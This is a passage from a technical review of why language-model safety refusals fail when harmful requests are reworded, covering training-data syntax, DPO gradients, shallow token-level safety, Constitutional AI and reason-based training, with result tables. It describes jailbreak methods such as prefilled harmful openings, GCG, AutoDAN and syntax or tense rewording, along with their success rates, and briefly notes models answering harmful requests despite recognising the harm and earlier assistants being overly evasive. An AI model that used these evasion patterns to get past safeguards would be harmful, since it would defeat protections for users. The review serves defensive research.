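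The paper's results don't support its conclusion that syntax, or sentence structure, is a necessary condition for refusal. Gemma refused 76 of the 100 harmful conditionals without any intervention, and it still refused most harmful commands after the command feature was removed. In Llama-3.1 8B, weakening the corresponding feature produced harmful compliance in only about 3% of cases. Refusal depends partly on a signal associated with commands, but models can still refuse a request because it is harmful when that signal is absent.

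### Commands in the training data

To investigate why a model would connect refusal with commands, Klerings and colleagues looked at the post-training data for three open model families and classified the last sentence of each English prompt as a command or a question.

| Model family | Training stage | Share of commands |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3 | SFT | 87% |
| Olmo-3 | DPO | 81% |
| Olmo-3 | Reinforcement learning | 84% |
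| Apertus | SFT | 59% |
| Apertus | Preference tuning | 81% |
| Tulu-3 | SFT | 73% |
| Tulu-3 | DPO | 82% |
| Tulu-3 | Reinforcement learning | 60% |

Between 96% and 97% of the sentences were in the active voice. People write to chatbots differently. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) classified 2,000 English prompts from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly, half from 2023 and half from 2025. Commands fell from 34.1% of the prompts that asked for something in 2023 to 28.0% in 2025. Questions seeking information stayed just under a third, at 31.4% in 2025. The rest were mostly statements, sentence fragments and pasted text without an instruction, and the last two were becoming more common.

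The training-data shares count only commands and questions, so these shares aren't directly comparable with them. Counted the same way, about 43% of the 2025 ChatGPT prompts were commands, still well below the lowest figure for any training stage. People who share their conversations may not be typical users, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many ordinary prompts take forms that are rare in training. Fragments, which often resemble the noun phrases that Gemma handled badly, made up about 9% of the requests in 2025.

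Models can learn to rely on sentence structure. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 examples in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern. The models then completed facts correctly more than 90% of the time in the familiar pattern, but only 40% to 51% of the time when the same facts appeared in a pattern from another subject area. Replacing key words with their opposites barely affected accuracy as long as the familiar pattern remained. Shaib and colleagues also found that borrowed sentence patterns could get past refusals in OLMo-2 7B and a GPT-4o model.

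That experiment tied structure to subject far more tightly than real training data does. It shows that models learn the shortcut easily, but it is unclear whether the shortage of other forms in real data is enough to teach them to use it when deciding whether to refuse.

*Mood Matters* reports that in the training data for Olmo-3 and Tulu-3, the safety examples have a more even mix of commands and questions than the rest, yet both model families still fail on other forms. Klerings and colleagues think the surplus of commands elsewhere in the data outweighs the safety examples. Alternatively, the safety examples may include many plain questions but very few conditionals, which their count wouldn't show.

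In Olmo-3 and Tulu-3, the difference between grammatical forms was already present after SFT. DPO and reinforcement learning then narrowed it for some forms and widened it for others.

### Training with more varied syntax

Klerings and colleagues tested their explanation by training three models. For each, they ran SFT on the base version of Llama-3.1 8B, which had no refusal training, using a tenth of the Tulu-3 data. One model saw no safety examples, one saw safety examples phrased as commands, and one saw safety examples in a mixture of forms. Safety examples made up 1% of the data for the last two models. The table gives the share of harmful requests for which at least one of ten answers was harmful.

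| Form of the test request | No safety examples | Commands only | Mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |
| Noun phrase | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Present-tense question | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Past-tense question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Future-tense question | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Passive question | 76% | 49% | 13% |

Safety examples phrased as commands eliminated failures on commands but barely changed the failure rate on conditionals. When the examples mixed grammatical forms, the average failure rate across the eight forms fell from 41% to about 12%. This is the best evidence in either study that the wording of training data affects which requests a model refuses, because the wording of the safety examples was the main difference between the two runs.

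Failures on conditionals fell from 85% to 8%, but failures on commands rose from 0% to 23%, probably because there were fewer safety examples phrased as commands while the rest of the data still rewarded following commands. The paper's summary gives 85% and 8% as the worst-case rates before and after, but commands had become the weakest form, so the worst-case rate fell only to 23%. Klerings and colleagues think the effect on commands might shrink with more training data.

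The first column is harder to explain with their account. Even without safety examples, the model gave harmful answers to 90% of conditionals and only 38% of commands, a difference of 52 points. Command-only safety training widened the difference to 85 points, so more than half of it was there before that training. Some of the initial difference may come from pretraining, from refusals hidden in the other data, or from the rewordings themselves. If a command asks for a finished piece of harmful writing and the conditional asks how someone might go about it, the conditional is easier to satisfy.

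Klerings and colleagues also found that general ability remained largely intact. With mixed forms instead of command-only examples, the score on a test of broad knowledge fell from 63.7% to 62.9%, while the score on grade-school mathematics rose from 56.9% to 59.5%. However, none of the four ability tests measures over-refusal. This omission matters because refusals of harmless requests increased along with refusals of harmful ones in both the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment and the steering experiment.

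The results come from English prompts and one modest SFT run for each mixture. Klerings and colleagues present the experiment as a test of the cause rather than a finished remedy, since any dataset will have some imbalance that a model can learn. The test requests also used the same eight forms as the mixed training examples, and the same model wrote both sets. As with the past-tense fine-tuning, success on trained forms is weak evidence of success on others. Leaving conditionals out of the mixture and then testing on them would show whether variety teaches a model to refuse a request regardless of its wording, or only to refuse the forms it was trained on.

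## What DPO learns about wordings it was not trained on

DPO directly trains a model only on the prompts in the dataset, so any change in how the model responds to other wordings is a side effect. This helps explain why DPO's effects are uneven across grammatical forms in Olmo-3 and Tulu-3.

### The loss and its gradient

Take a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. DPO adjusts the model to reduce the loss

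L = −log σ(m)

where m, the margin, is

m = β × [log(π(y⁺|x) ÷ π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) ÷ π_ref(y⁻|x))]

π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. Each logarithm, or log-ratio, is positive if training has made that answer more probable and negative if less probable. The function σ(m) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵐ) turns the margin into the model's implied preference, which is its estimate of the probability that a labeller will choose y⁺ over y⁻. When β is small, the probabilities have to change a lot to produce a given margin.

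The log-ratio can stand in for a reward because the best model under a given reward and penalty follows a formula called the exponential tilt. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) rearranges that formula to express the reward in terms of the model's probabilities. The result includes a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels out of the margin because both answers share it.

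Each training step moves the model's parameters in the direction

β × (1 − σ(m)) × [∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)]

The part in square brackets makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. The factor 1 − σ(m) is the gradient weight, which scales the pair's contribution to the update. It is 0.5 at the start, when both log-ratios are zero, and approaches zero as the margin m grows.

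Suppose the prompt is "How do I get a red wine stain out of a cotton shirt?" The preferred answer recommends cold water, and the rejected one recommends hot water, which can set the stain. With β = 0.1 and log-ratios of +5 for the preferred answer and −15 for the rejected one, the margin is 0.1 × 20 = 2. This implies an 88% probability that the cold-water answer is preferred. The gradient weight is 0.12, about a quarter of its initial value, and would fall to 0.02 at a margin of 4. The model has largely learned this pair, so further training on it will change little.

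A log-ratio of −15 means that the hot-water answer is about 3 million times less probable than before. In a 100-token answer, lowering each token's probability by about 14% is enough to produce this change, because the reductions multiply.

Now suppose someone writes, "A cotton shirt has a red wine stain. Please advise on its removal." If the log-ratios for the same two answers are only +1 and −1, the margin is 0.2 and the implied preference is 55%, slightly above chance.

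The implied preference is relative to the starting model, so it doesn't determine which answer the model will give. Training has multiplied the odds of cold water over hot by e²⁰ on the original prompt and by e², or about 7.4, on the reworded one. If the starting model was 50 times as likely to recommend hot water as cold under either wording, cold water is now about 10 million times as probable as hot on the original prompt. On the reworded one, hot water is still almost seven times as probable as cold, so training has moved the model in the right direction without changing its usual answer.

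### Why some of the training transfers

The DPO loss is an average over the training pairs and contains no term for any other prompt. If a model stored its answers to each prompt separately, like entries in a table, training on the first wording would leave the second at an implied preference of 50%. But a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt. A small training step on prompt x changes the margin on a reworded prompt x′ by about

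η × (1 − σ(m)) × ⟨∇m(x′), ∇m(x)⟩

where η is the step size. The inner product in angle brackets is large when the same changes to the parameters would raise both margins. It is near zero when the two margins depend on unrelated features, and it can be negative, in which case learning one pair makes the model worse on the other.

In the example, the rewording gained a tenth of the original's margin. At that ratio, the original would need a margin of 20 to bring the rewording up to 2. The original's gradient weight would then be about two billionths, so training would effectively have stopped long before. A real dataset has thousands of pairs, and a reworded prompt can gain a little from many of them, so DPO can narrow the gap on wordings that weren't in the training data. Some of the gap usually remains because each training pair stops contributing once the model has learned it, even if the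 margins on the rewordings are still small.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out what this transfer depends on in a simplified case. They held the model's internal representations fixed and trained only the layer that turns them into token probabilities. The effect of a training pair on a new pair then depends on whether the answers contain the same tokens and how similar the representations are at each token. Rewording only the prompt leaves the answer tokens unchanged, so the transfer depends mainly on whether the model represents the two prompts similarly. That fits Andriushchenko and Flammarion's hypothesis about why refusals carry over to other languages more easily than to the past tense.

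### DPO's reward compared with a separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 but left open how well it generalizes out of distribution compared with a separate reward model. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained DPO's implicit reward model and a separate one on the same preference data, using models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, and checked how often each ranked the preferred answer higher.

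On new data from the training source, DPO's reward and the separate reward model were about equally accurate, with the separate model more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On data from other sources, the separate model was more accurate in over 90%. The average difference in accuracy was 3%, and the largest was 7%. In one test, Lin and colleagues changed only the source of the prompts. They trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, with labels from the same people, and DPO's reward was again less accurate. But news articles differ from Reddit posts in much more than wording.

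The difference also affected later training. Lin and colleagues ran two more rounds of DPO on a 2-billion-parameter model, using one reward or the other to label the new pairs. The model's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the separate reward model, but only to 11.1% with DPO's own reward.

Razin and colleagues looked for the cause and found that DPO's reward relies more on the specific tokens in an answer than a separate reward model does. In their clearest experiment, each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four preferred answers that expressed agreement and four rejected answers that expressed disagreement, and trained four small models on them. Both kinds of reward ranked the original answers correctly every time, including for statements not seen in training. When the answers were reworded, the separate reward model still ranked every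 pair correctly, while DPO's reward ranked only about 2% of them correctly.

DPO raises the probability of particular tokens at the expense of others. "Yes, I do" and "Absolutely" can both mean agreement, but raising the probability of the first may lower that of the second. A separate reward model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole answer, which is likely to be similar for both.

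The results on ordinary preference data were less extreme. Razin and colleagues trained six models on either general chat or mathematics.

| Training data | Test data | Accuracy of separate reward model | Accuracy of DPO's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat with reworded or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
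| Mathematics | Mathematics from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

After training on mathematics, DPO's reward was close to chance on mathematical answers in an unfamiliar style. After training on chat, however, its accuracy fell by only 4.4 points when the answers were reworded or translated, compared with 8.7 points for the separate reward model. DPO was still less accurate than the separate model on the reworded answers because it had been less accurate on the original ones. It did better than the separate model when the subject changed.

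These tests also reword the answers rather than the prompts. Refusals are a favourable case for DPO because their wording varies little from one request to another. In the agreement experiment, DPO's reward was perfect on new prompts as long as the answers were familiar. Razin and colleagues cite a proof by Im and Li that this kind of transfer can occur when the same answers appear in training and testing. However, the new prompts shared a format with the training prompts, and harmful answers have no standard wording. DPO may therefore teach a model to give a familiar refusal to a new prompt without making every harmful answer to it less likely.

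### When safety depends on the first few tokens

A drawback of the standard refusal opening is that the effect of safety tuning can be concentrated in those first few tokens, as Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) described in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared safety-tuned models with their base versions, token by token, on harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. The models' probabilities differed most in the first few tokens and were much closer further into the answer.

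Changing only the opening of a model's answers can make it look safe. The base version of Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues started its answers with a phrase such as "I cannot", the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one, so a model can reduce its loss during safety tuning by learning little more than how to begin its answers.

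The weakness appears when the answer begins in some other way. The tuned Llama-2 model gave almost no harmful answers on its own, but it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first 40.

A change of wording could have a similar effect by making the usual opening less likely. Suppose a model begins with a refusal 99% of the time on a familiar wording and 70% of the time on a new one. If all its other openings lead to unsafe answers, the rate of unsafe answers rises from 1% to 30%. If the model still gives a safe answer after nine in ten of those openings, the rate rises only from 0.1% to 3%.

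Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 for this kind of recovery with 256 examples in which a harmful answer begins and then turns into a refusal. Afterwards, the model continued harmfully in 2.8% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 4.5% when given the first 40. The training also helped against GCG, an attack that adds an optimized string of characters to the prompt. The attack's success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on one set of requests and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another. The model's win rate on ordinary instructions dropped slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The GCG result suggests that better recovery can help with unfamiliar prompts, but Qi and colleagues didn't test paraphrases.

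Qi and colleagues trace this shallowness to the training data and to the answers a model samples during RLHF. People don't write example answers that start harmfully and then refuse, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening for RLHF to penalise. DPO isn't the source, at least in Llama-2, which Meta tuned with SFT and RLHF.

### Splitting DPO's goal in two

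Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, build on that work but attribute more of the problem to DPO. They identify two flaws in its gradient. DPO rewards making a refusal more likely relative to a harmful answer, rather than making the refusal likely in itself, so the gradient shrinks once the difference is large enough. It also does nothing to limit the probability of answers that appear in neither half of a training pair.

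Suppose, as an extreme case, that the starting model gives a refusal 1% of the time, a particular harmful answer 90% of the time, and something else 9% of the time. With β = 0.5, the value Zhao and colleagues used, DPO could reach a margin of 2 by cutting the harmful answer to 1.6% and leaving the refusal at 1%. The gradient weight would then be 0.12, and about 97% of the probability would be on answers that don't appear in the loss, which could be safe or unsafe. SFT would still raise the refusal's probability at almost full strength, because its push fades only as the refusal becomes nearly certain.

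Their remedy, Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR), uses a separate loss term for each response in the pair. The first is SFT on refusals, including recovery examples like those of Qi and colleagues. The second lowers the probability of the harmful answer relative to the starting model, and its effect weakens as that probability falls. A weighted version, W-DOOR, concentrates the refusal training on the tokens that matter most for switching from a harmful answer to a refusal, such as "cannot".

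Zhao and colleagues trained two small models that had already been tuned for chat, Llama-3 8B and Gemma-2 2B. Every method used the same 400 harmful requests and 400 ordinary instructions. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3 8B.

| Method | Harmful opening supplied | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% |
| SFT with recovery examples | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% |
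| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% |

DPO did much worse than SFT when the attack supplied a harmful opening for the answer, as the gradient analysis predicts. But the two methods were about equal against GCG and AutoDAN, which use automated search to alter the prompt. On Gemma-2, DPO did slightly better than SFT against GCG and slightly worse against AutoDAN. The ranking of DPO and SFT therefore varied across attacks, although Zhao and colleagues say that the ranking of methods stays consistent. So the evidence that DPO is worse applies more to answers that already begin harmfully than to unfamiliar prompts.

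DOOR and W-DOOR beat both methods on GCG in both models, by about four or five points, without using any new requests. This is some evidence that a better loss can improve behaviour on new prompts. However, none of the attacks is a plain paraphrase, so the size of the benefit for ordinary rewording is unknown.

The choice of β = 0.5 may also have weakened DPO. At that value, the gradient weight falls to 0.12 when the two log-ratios differ by 4. At β = 0.1, they would have to differ by 20, so DPO would keep widening the gap for longer. A lower β might have increased refusals of harmless requests, where DPO was already worse than SFT. On a test of over-refusal, Llama-3's refusal rate rose from 40.9% to 45.6% with DPO but fell slightly, to 39.6%, with SFT.

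### Two comparisons with opposite results

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a student workshop at the computational linguistics conference EACL, found DPO far safer than SFT. *Adversarial Paraphrasing Red-Teaming for LLaMA, Mistral & Pythia* (Luebbers, 2025), a small project for a course on AI safety, found SFT far better than DPO. The two studies trained the methods on very different data.

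| Study | Starting point | Safety data for SFT | Safety data for DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Chat models | 400 requests with refusals, some after a harmful opening | The same 400 requests, with a refusal and a harmful answer to each |
| Janiak and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | None | 10,796 examples, each with a safe and an unsafe answer |
| Luebbers | Base models | 580 requests with refusals | 580 requests with a preferred and a rejected answer |

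Janiak and colleagues first trained LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, with SFT on ordinary instructions. Starting from that SFT model, they ran four kinds of preference tuning on a mixture of instructions and safety data: RLHF using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm; DPO; KTO, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad; and ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss. They also tested the SFT model with best-of-16 sampling, which uses the reward model from the RLHF run to choose the best of 16 answers.

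The next table shows the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer at temperature 1. A larger Llama model judged whether each answer was safe, and it agreed with human labels 98.4% of the time.

| Method | Same source as training | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| SFT, best of 16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| RLHF | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
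| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |

SFT's poor result is weak evidence about the method, because the SFT model was the only one in the comparison without safety data. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and say they wanted to isolate the effect of adding that data. The four preference-tuning methods are easier to compare with one another. DPO and RLHF held up best on the two outside datasets. DPO also refused fewer than 3% of harmless prompts, so its result didn't come from refusing everything.

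Best-of-16 selection and RLHF used the same reward model, but on DataAdvisor the unsafe-answer rate was 73.9% with selection and 2.0% with RLHF. Selection can only help if at least one of the 16 answers is safe. RLHF changed what the model wrote, even on prompts from a source it had never seen, which is strong evidence that safety training can transfer between requests.

The ranking among preference-tuning methods doesn't hold for every model. When Janiak and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Qwen2, a newer model, DPO's unsafe-answer rate was 7.3% on the training source and about 42% on each outside dataset. KTO, which had done much worse than DPO on LLaMA-7B, had a rate of 1.7% on the training source and 16.9% and 15.8% on the outside datasets. A fixed flaw or strength in the DPO loss can't explain the results on both models. The starting model matters too, which is expected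 if transfer depends on the model's representations. The outside datasets contain different requests rather than reworded ones, so the study measures a related kind of transfer, not robustness to paraphrase.

Luebbers tested three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 64 harmful prompts, each in four versions. One version was the original, and the other three changed its vocabulary, its sentence structure or, more loosely, its meaning.

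| Training | Refused | Harmful answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 41% | 53% |
| DPO | 17% | 22% | 61% |
| SFT | 89% | 8% | 3% |

The last column assumes that no answer counted as both a refusal and harmful. DPO almost halved the harmful answers, but refusals rose by less than two-thirds of that drop. The rest of the drop was matched by a rise in answers that were neither, which fits Zhao and colleagues' point that DPO doesn't control which answers gain probability.

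However, the test put DPO at a disadvantage. Developers normally run DPO after SFT, when the model can already write the preferred kind of answer. Luebbers appears to have applied it directly to base models, which refused only 6% of the time. SFT teaches a base model to write refusals, while DPO can reduce much of its loss by making the rejected answers less likely.

The 89% figure averages the original prompts together with their rewordings, so it doesn't measure how much refusal dropped when the wording changed. Luebbers describes the SFT data as paraphrase-aware but doesn't report whether any of the 64 test prompts, or close versions of them, were among the 580 training examples. The project's summary also gives no over-refusal rate, which matters because a model that refused every request would have scored 100%. The result is good evidence that a few hundred examples can teach a base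 model to refuse, but weak evidence that SFT handles new wordings better than DPO.

### Is DPO at fault, or the training prompts?

The argument against DPO is based on two problems with its loss. The training signal from each preference pair can fade before the model gives the right answer, and the reward depends heavily on that answer's exact tokens. DOOR outperformed DPO with the same 400 requests, which suggests that these problems affect performance in practice.

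But most of that evidence concerns changes in the answer, and models trained without DPO also fail on reworded prompts. Klerings and colleagues, using only SFT, cut failures on conditionals from 85% to 8% by mixing the grammatical forms of the safety examples. None of the DPO studies improved results on new wordings as much by changing the loss alone. The comparison isn't quite even, because the mixed examples included conditionals, but it suggests that narrow training prompts are the more likely main cause of the failures.

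The fading gradient weight may even be an advantage when the training data is varied. In the wine-stain example, the original prompt had a gradient weight of 0.12. If the reworded prompt were also in the dataset, its weight would be 0.45, so DPO would push almost four times as hard on the wording the model handled badly. SFT similarly tends to push harder on answers that are still improbable, but neither method can do this for a wording that isn't in the data.

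A fairly small experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Starting from one SFT model, researchers would train four versions, using either DPO or DOOR, with each request in either one wording or several. They would then test all four on harmful and harmless requests in a grammatical form that none had seen. If the main problem is the training prompts, varied wording should help both methods by a similar amount. If it is the loss, DPO should stay well behind DOOR even with varied prompts. The experiments on DPO's reward and on safety training with DPO used models with at most about 8 billion parameters, so it would be worth including a larger one, whose representations of two wordings may be more alike.

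## Constitutional AI and training on principles or reasons

DPO takes the preferences in its dataset as given. In Constitutional AI, a model generates those preferences by applying written principles to decide which answer is better, so it can use a one-sentence principle to decide thousands of comparisons. But the finished model learns the principles only through examples, each with a particular wording.

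### Critique, revision and fine-tuning

Bai and colleagues began with an assistant trained only to be helpful and gave it 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of these while trying to get such answers from a model. A language model wrote the other 140,335 by following examples.

The assistant answered each prompt, criticised its answer using a principle drawn at random from a set of 16, and rewrote the answer. It went through this cycle four times per prompt. Suppose one principle rules out condescension, and someone asks, "How long should I boil an egg?" In its first answer, the assistant says that everybody knows this and gives the cooking time. It then criticises the answer as condescending and rewrites it to give only the cooking time.

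Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a base model on the prompts and revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful answers, but left out the critiques and principles. The base model therefore learned from the egg question followed by a polite answer, as in any other SFT.

The critiques may not have mattered much. They were often inaccurate or overstated, and larger models' revisions scored almost as well without them. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the instruction to remove harmful content.

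### AI rankings and reinforcement learning

In the second phase, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. A judge, normally a pretrained language model, receives the conversation, both answers and a principle from another set of 16. The probabilities it assigns to the two answers become the training label for a reward model. If the judge gives answer A a 90% probability, the reward model learns to score A higher than B by about log(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or 2.2.

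Bai and colleagues also tried a judge that wrote out its reasoning before choosing. It was more accurate on their test comparisons, but it almost always gave its choice a probability near 100%, and the models trained on its labels gave more extreme answers. Limiting its probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better.

The reward model learned from 182,831 of these AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then used almost 1.3 million prompts, about 86% of them written by models.

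| Step | Which model does it | Is the principle in view? |
|---|---|---|
| Critique and revision | Helpful assistant | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on revisions | Base model | No |
| Ranking pairs of answers | AI judge | Yes |
| Scoring answers | Reward model | No |
| Answering users | Final model | No |

### Where wording enters

A million prompts can still contain few ways of phrasing a request. Crowdworkers who are trying to provoke a model write in a particular style, and a model that generates more prompts from their examples will tend to copy that style. If the crowdworkers rarely phrased requests as conditionals or noun phrases, those forms are probably rare in the generated prompts too.

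The judge also has to recognise the problem in the request as worded. If it assigns the better answer a probability of 90% under a familiar wording but only 60% under an odd one, the difference in scores that the reward model learns drops from 2.2 to 0.41, which weakens the incentive to favour the better answer during reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues found that spreading the comparisons over 16 principles made the reward model's scores more robust. Using several principles makes the labels less dependent on how any one is phrased, but the judge still reads each request in only one wording.

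After training, the model has only what it learned from the examples and can't look up the principle to check whether it covers an oddly phrased prompt. It will therefore apply the principle to a new wording only if it represents that wording much like the ones it trained on.

Training on a principle can reduce errors under every wording and still leave a gap between wordings. Suppose an assistant is condescending in 20% of its answers, however people phrase their questions. Training removes 95% of these failures on familiar wordings, and half of that improvement carries over to unfamiliar ones. The failure rate drops to 1% on familiar wordings and 10.5% on unfamiliar ones. Both rates are lower than before, but they now differ by 9.5 points.

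Principles work best on faults that someone has identified. Written principles helped Bai and colleagues train a model that, unlike their earlier assistant, was almost never evasive. With too much reinforcement learning, however, the model began adding stock reassurances to most of its answers to provocative prompts, telling users that they were valued and cared for. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. A developer can fix this kind of fault with a written principle because the fault is in the answers, but a principle about answers does not add missing wordings to the training prompts.

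### What the tests of Constitutional AI measured

Bai and colleagues compared their models by having crowdworkers converse with two at a time and choose the better answer to each message. In 8,135 comparisons on harmlessness, the models that had completed both phases beat those trained with human feedback about harm, but models that had completed only the first phase did not.

Part of that advantage came from a change in the instructions. The human-feedback models had learned from labels that often rewarded evasive answers, but the crowdworkers in the new test were told to prefer answers that engaged with the question. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this probably lowered the older models' scores.

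The test conversations were also new but similar to those in the training data, so they are a weak test of unfamiliar wording. Gaikwad found that Constitutional AI had the lowest intercept but gave no separate figure for it on reworded prompts. Neither study isolates the effect of rewording on a model trained with Constitutional AI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures on past-tense requests can't be attributed to Constitutional AI alone, because its developer combined several kinds of training.

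The best evidence from open models concerns a variation on the method. Researchers train the model to write out the explanation of why an answer is harmful, rather than discarding that explanation.

### Do refusals depend on reasoning?

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, tested whether chat models need to reason in order to refuse. For each attention head (a component that carries information between tokens), they trained a simple classifier to tell right answers to common-sense questions from wrong ones using only that head's activity. Then, within the first 11 layers, they disabled the 10% of heads with the most accurate classifiers.

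| Model | Common-sense accuracy, before | After | Safe answers to harmful requests, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 41.4% | 23.8% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Llama-2 13B | 48.7% | 33.4% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 51.3% | 32.8% | 97.0% | 98.2% |

The models lost between a third and two-fifths of their common-sense accuracy but remained just as safe. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models refuse harmful requests without understanding why those requests are harmful, and that this makes the models easy to fool with indirect phrasing.

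The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The harmful requests came from standard collections of mostly direct requests, which a model can probably recognise as harmful without much reasoning. If Hu and colleagues had repeated the test with reworded requests, they could have seen whether reasoning matters more when the harm is less obvious.

The safety score counts any harmless answer as safe, so a damaged model that wrote nonsense would pass. In the first 11 layers, the classifiers were right only about half the time, no better than guessing, so the choice of "reasoning" heads may have been close to random. Disabling any tenth of the early heads might have had the same effect.

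### Training on written reasons

For their main experiment, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o write the reasoning behind the answers to 16,000 ordinary instructions and the refusals of 4,000 harmful requests. GPT-4o explained what was harmful and why a refusal was right or, for harmless requests, why the request was safe and how to reach the answer. They then trained four base models to write the reasoning before the answer, and trained the same models on the answers alone for comparison.

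The test was SorryBench, which covers 44 categories of harmful request and alters each request in 20 ways. Some alterations change the writing style, such as by adding slang or misspellings or by phrasing the request as a question. Others add persuasion, encode the text or translate it. The table shows the rate of unsafe answers after training on answers alone, followed by the rate after training with reasons.

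| Model | Original requests | Changed writing style | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 43.9% → 14.1% | 31.9% → 11.3% | 50.3% → 7.8% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 21.1% → 13.4% | 19.0% → 13.2% | 15.5% → 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 16.8% → 10.2% | 13.9% → 5.8% | 15.6% → 5.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 52.1% → 9.6% | 37.2% → 8.4% | 52.9% → 8.2% |

Training on reasons made all four models safer, but the benefit was generally no larger for requests rewritten in new styles. In three models, the failure rate fell by a slightly smaller proportion on restyled requests than on the originals. But in Llama-3.1 8B, it fell by 59% on restyled requests and 39% on the originals. Restyling didn't raise the average failure rate before this training, but rates varied a lot between styles, so a particular style could still have been effective at causing failures.

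The results for translated requests are more encouraging. In every model, the proportional drop was larger for translated requests than for the originals, as one would expect if reasons carry over better than bare refusals. This is possibly because a model that first writes down what the user is asking for turns an unfamiliar text into a familiar description.

However, each reason also gave the models an extra paragraph about harm, written by a much stronger model, and some of the benefit may come from this additional text rather than from the habit of reasoning. General reasoning skill is not enough, since Hu and colleagues found that two versions of Phi-4-Reasoning, a model built for logic and problem-solving, did much worse on the safety tests.

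### Weighting the reasoning and the answer separately

A model's reasoning and its answer don't always agree. In about 15% of the remaining failures, a model reasoned correctly and then gave an unsafe answer, or reasoned badly and then gave a safe one. Similarly, the o1 models noted the possible harm in past-tense requests and answered anyway. Ordinary DPO treats the whole response as a unit, so it can't focus more of the training on the part that went wrong.

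Alignment-Weighted DPO does this by splitting the loss in two:

L = w₁ × L(reasoning) + w₂ × L(answer)

A judge scores the harmfulness of the reasoning and the answer in both the preferred and rejected responses. If the reasoning scores differ by 1 point and the answer scores differ by 4, the weights are w₁ = 1/5 for the reasoning and w₂ = 4/5 for the answer, so most of the update goes to the answer.

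The next table gives the average rate of unsafe answers over the original requests and all 20 alterations.

| Model | SFT with reasons | DPO without reasons | Alignment-Weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 7.6% | 9.1% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 7.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 5.4% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.6% | 3.8% | 0.9% |

Alignment-Weighted DPO was the safest in every case, but even plain DPO was safer than SFT with reasons on three of the four models. Plain DPO was weakest on translated requests. On Llama-2, it gave unsafe answers to 26.4% of them, compared with 4.1% for Alignment-Weighted DPO.

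The two kinds of DPO were also trained on different prompts. Hu and colleagues used more ordinary harmful requests for plain DPO, but built the weighted version's training pairs from WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts, so its training included disguised requests. This may explain part of the difference in the table. The weighting probably helps too, because the weighted version still did better in a separate comparison on Llama-3.1 8B that used the same data for both.

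Hu and colleagues also added a marker to the prompts that made the model skip its written reasoning, and the model's answers were still safe. This suggests that training had changed the model's immediate response, so it did not need to work through the reasons each time.

### Answers, reasons and preferences on three models

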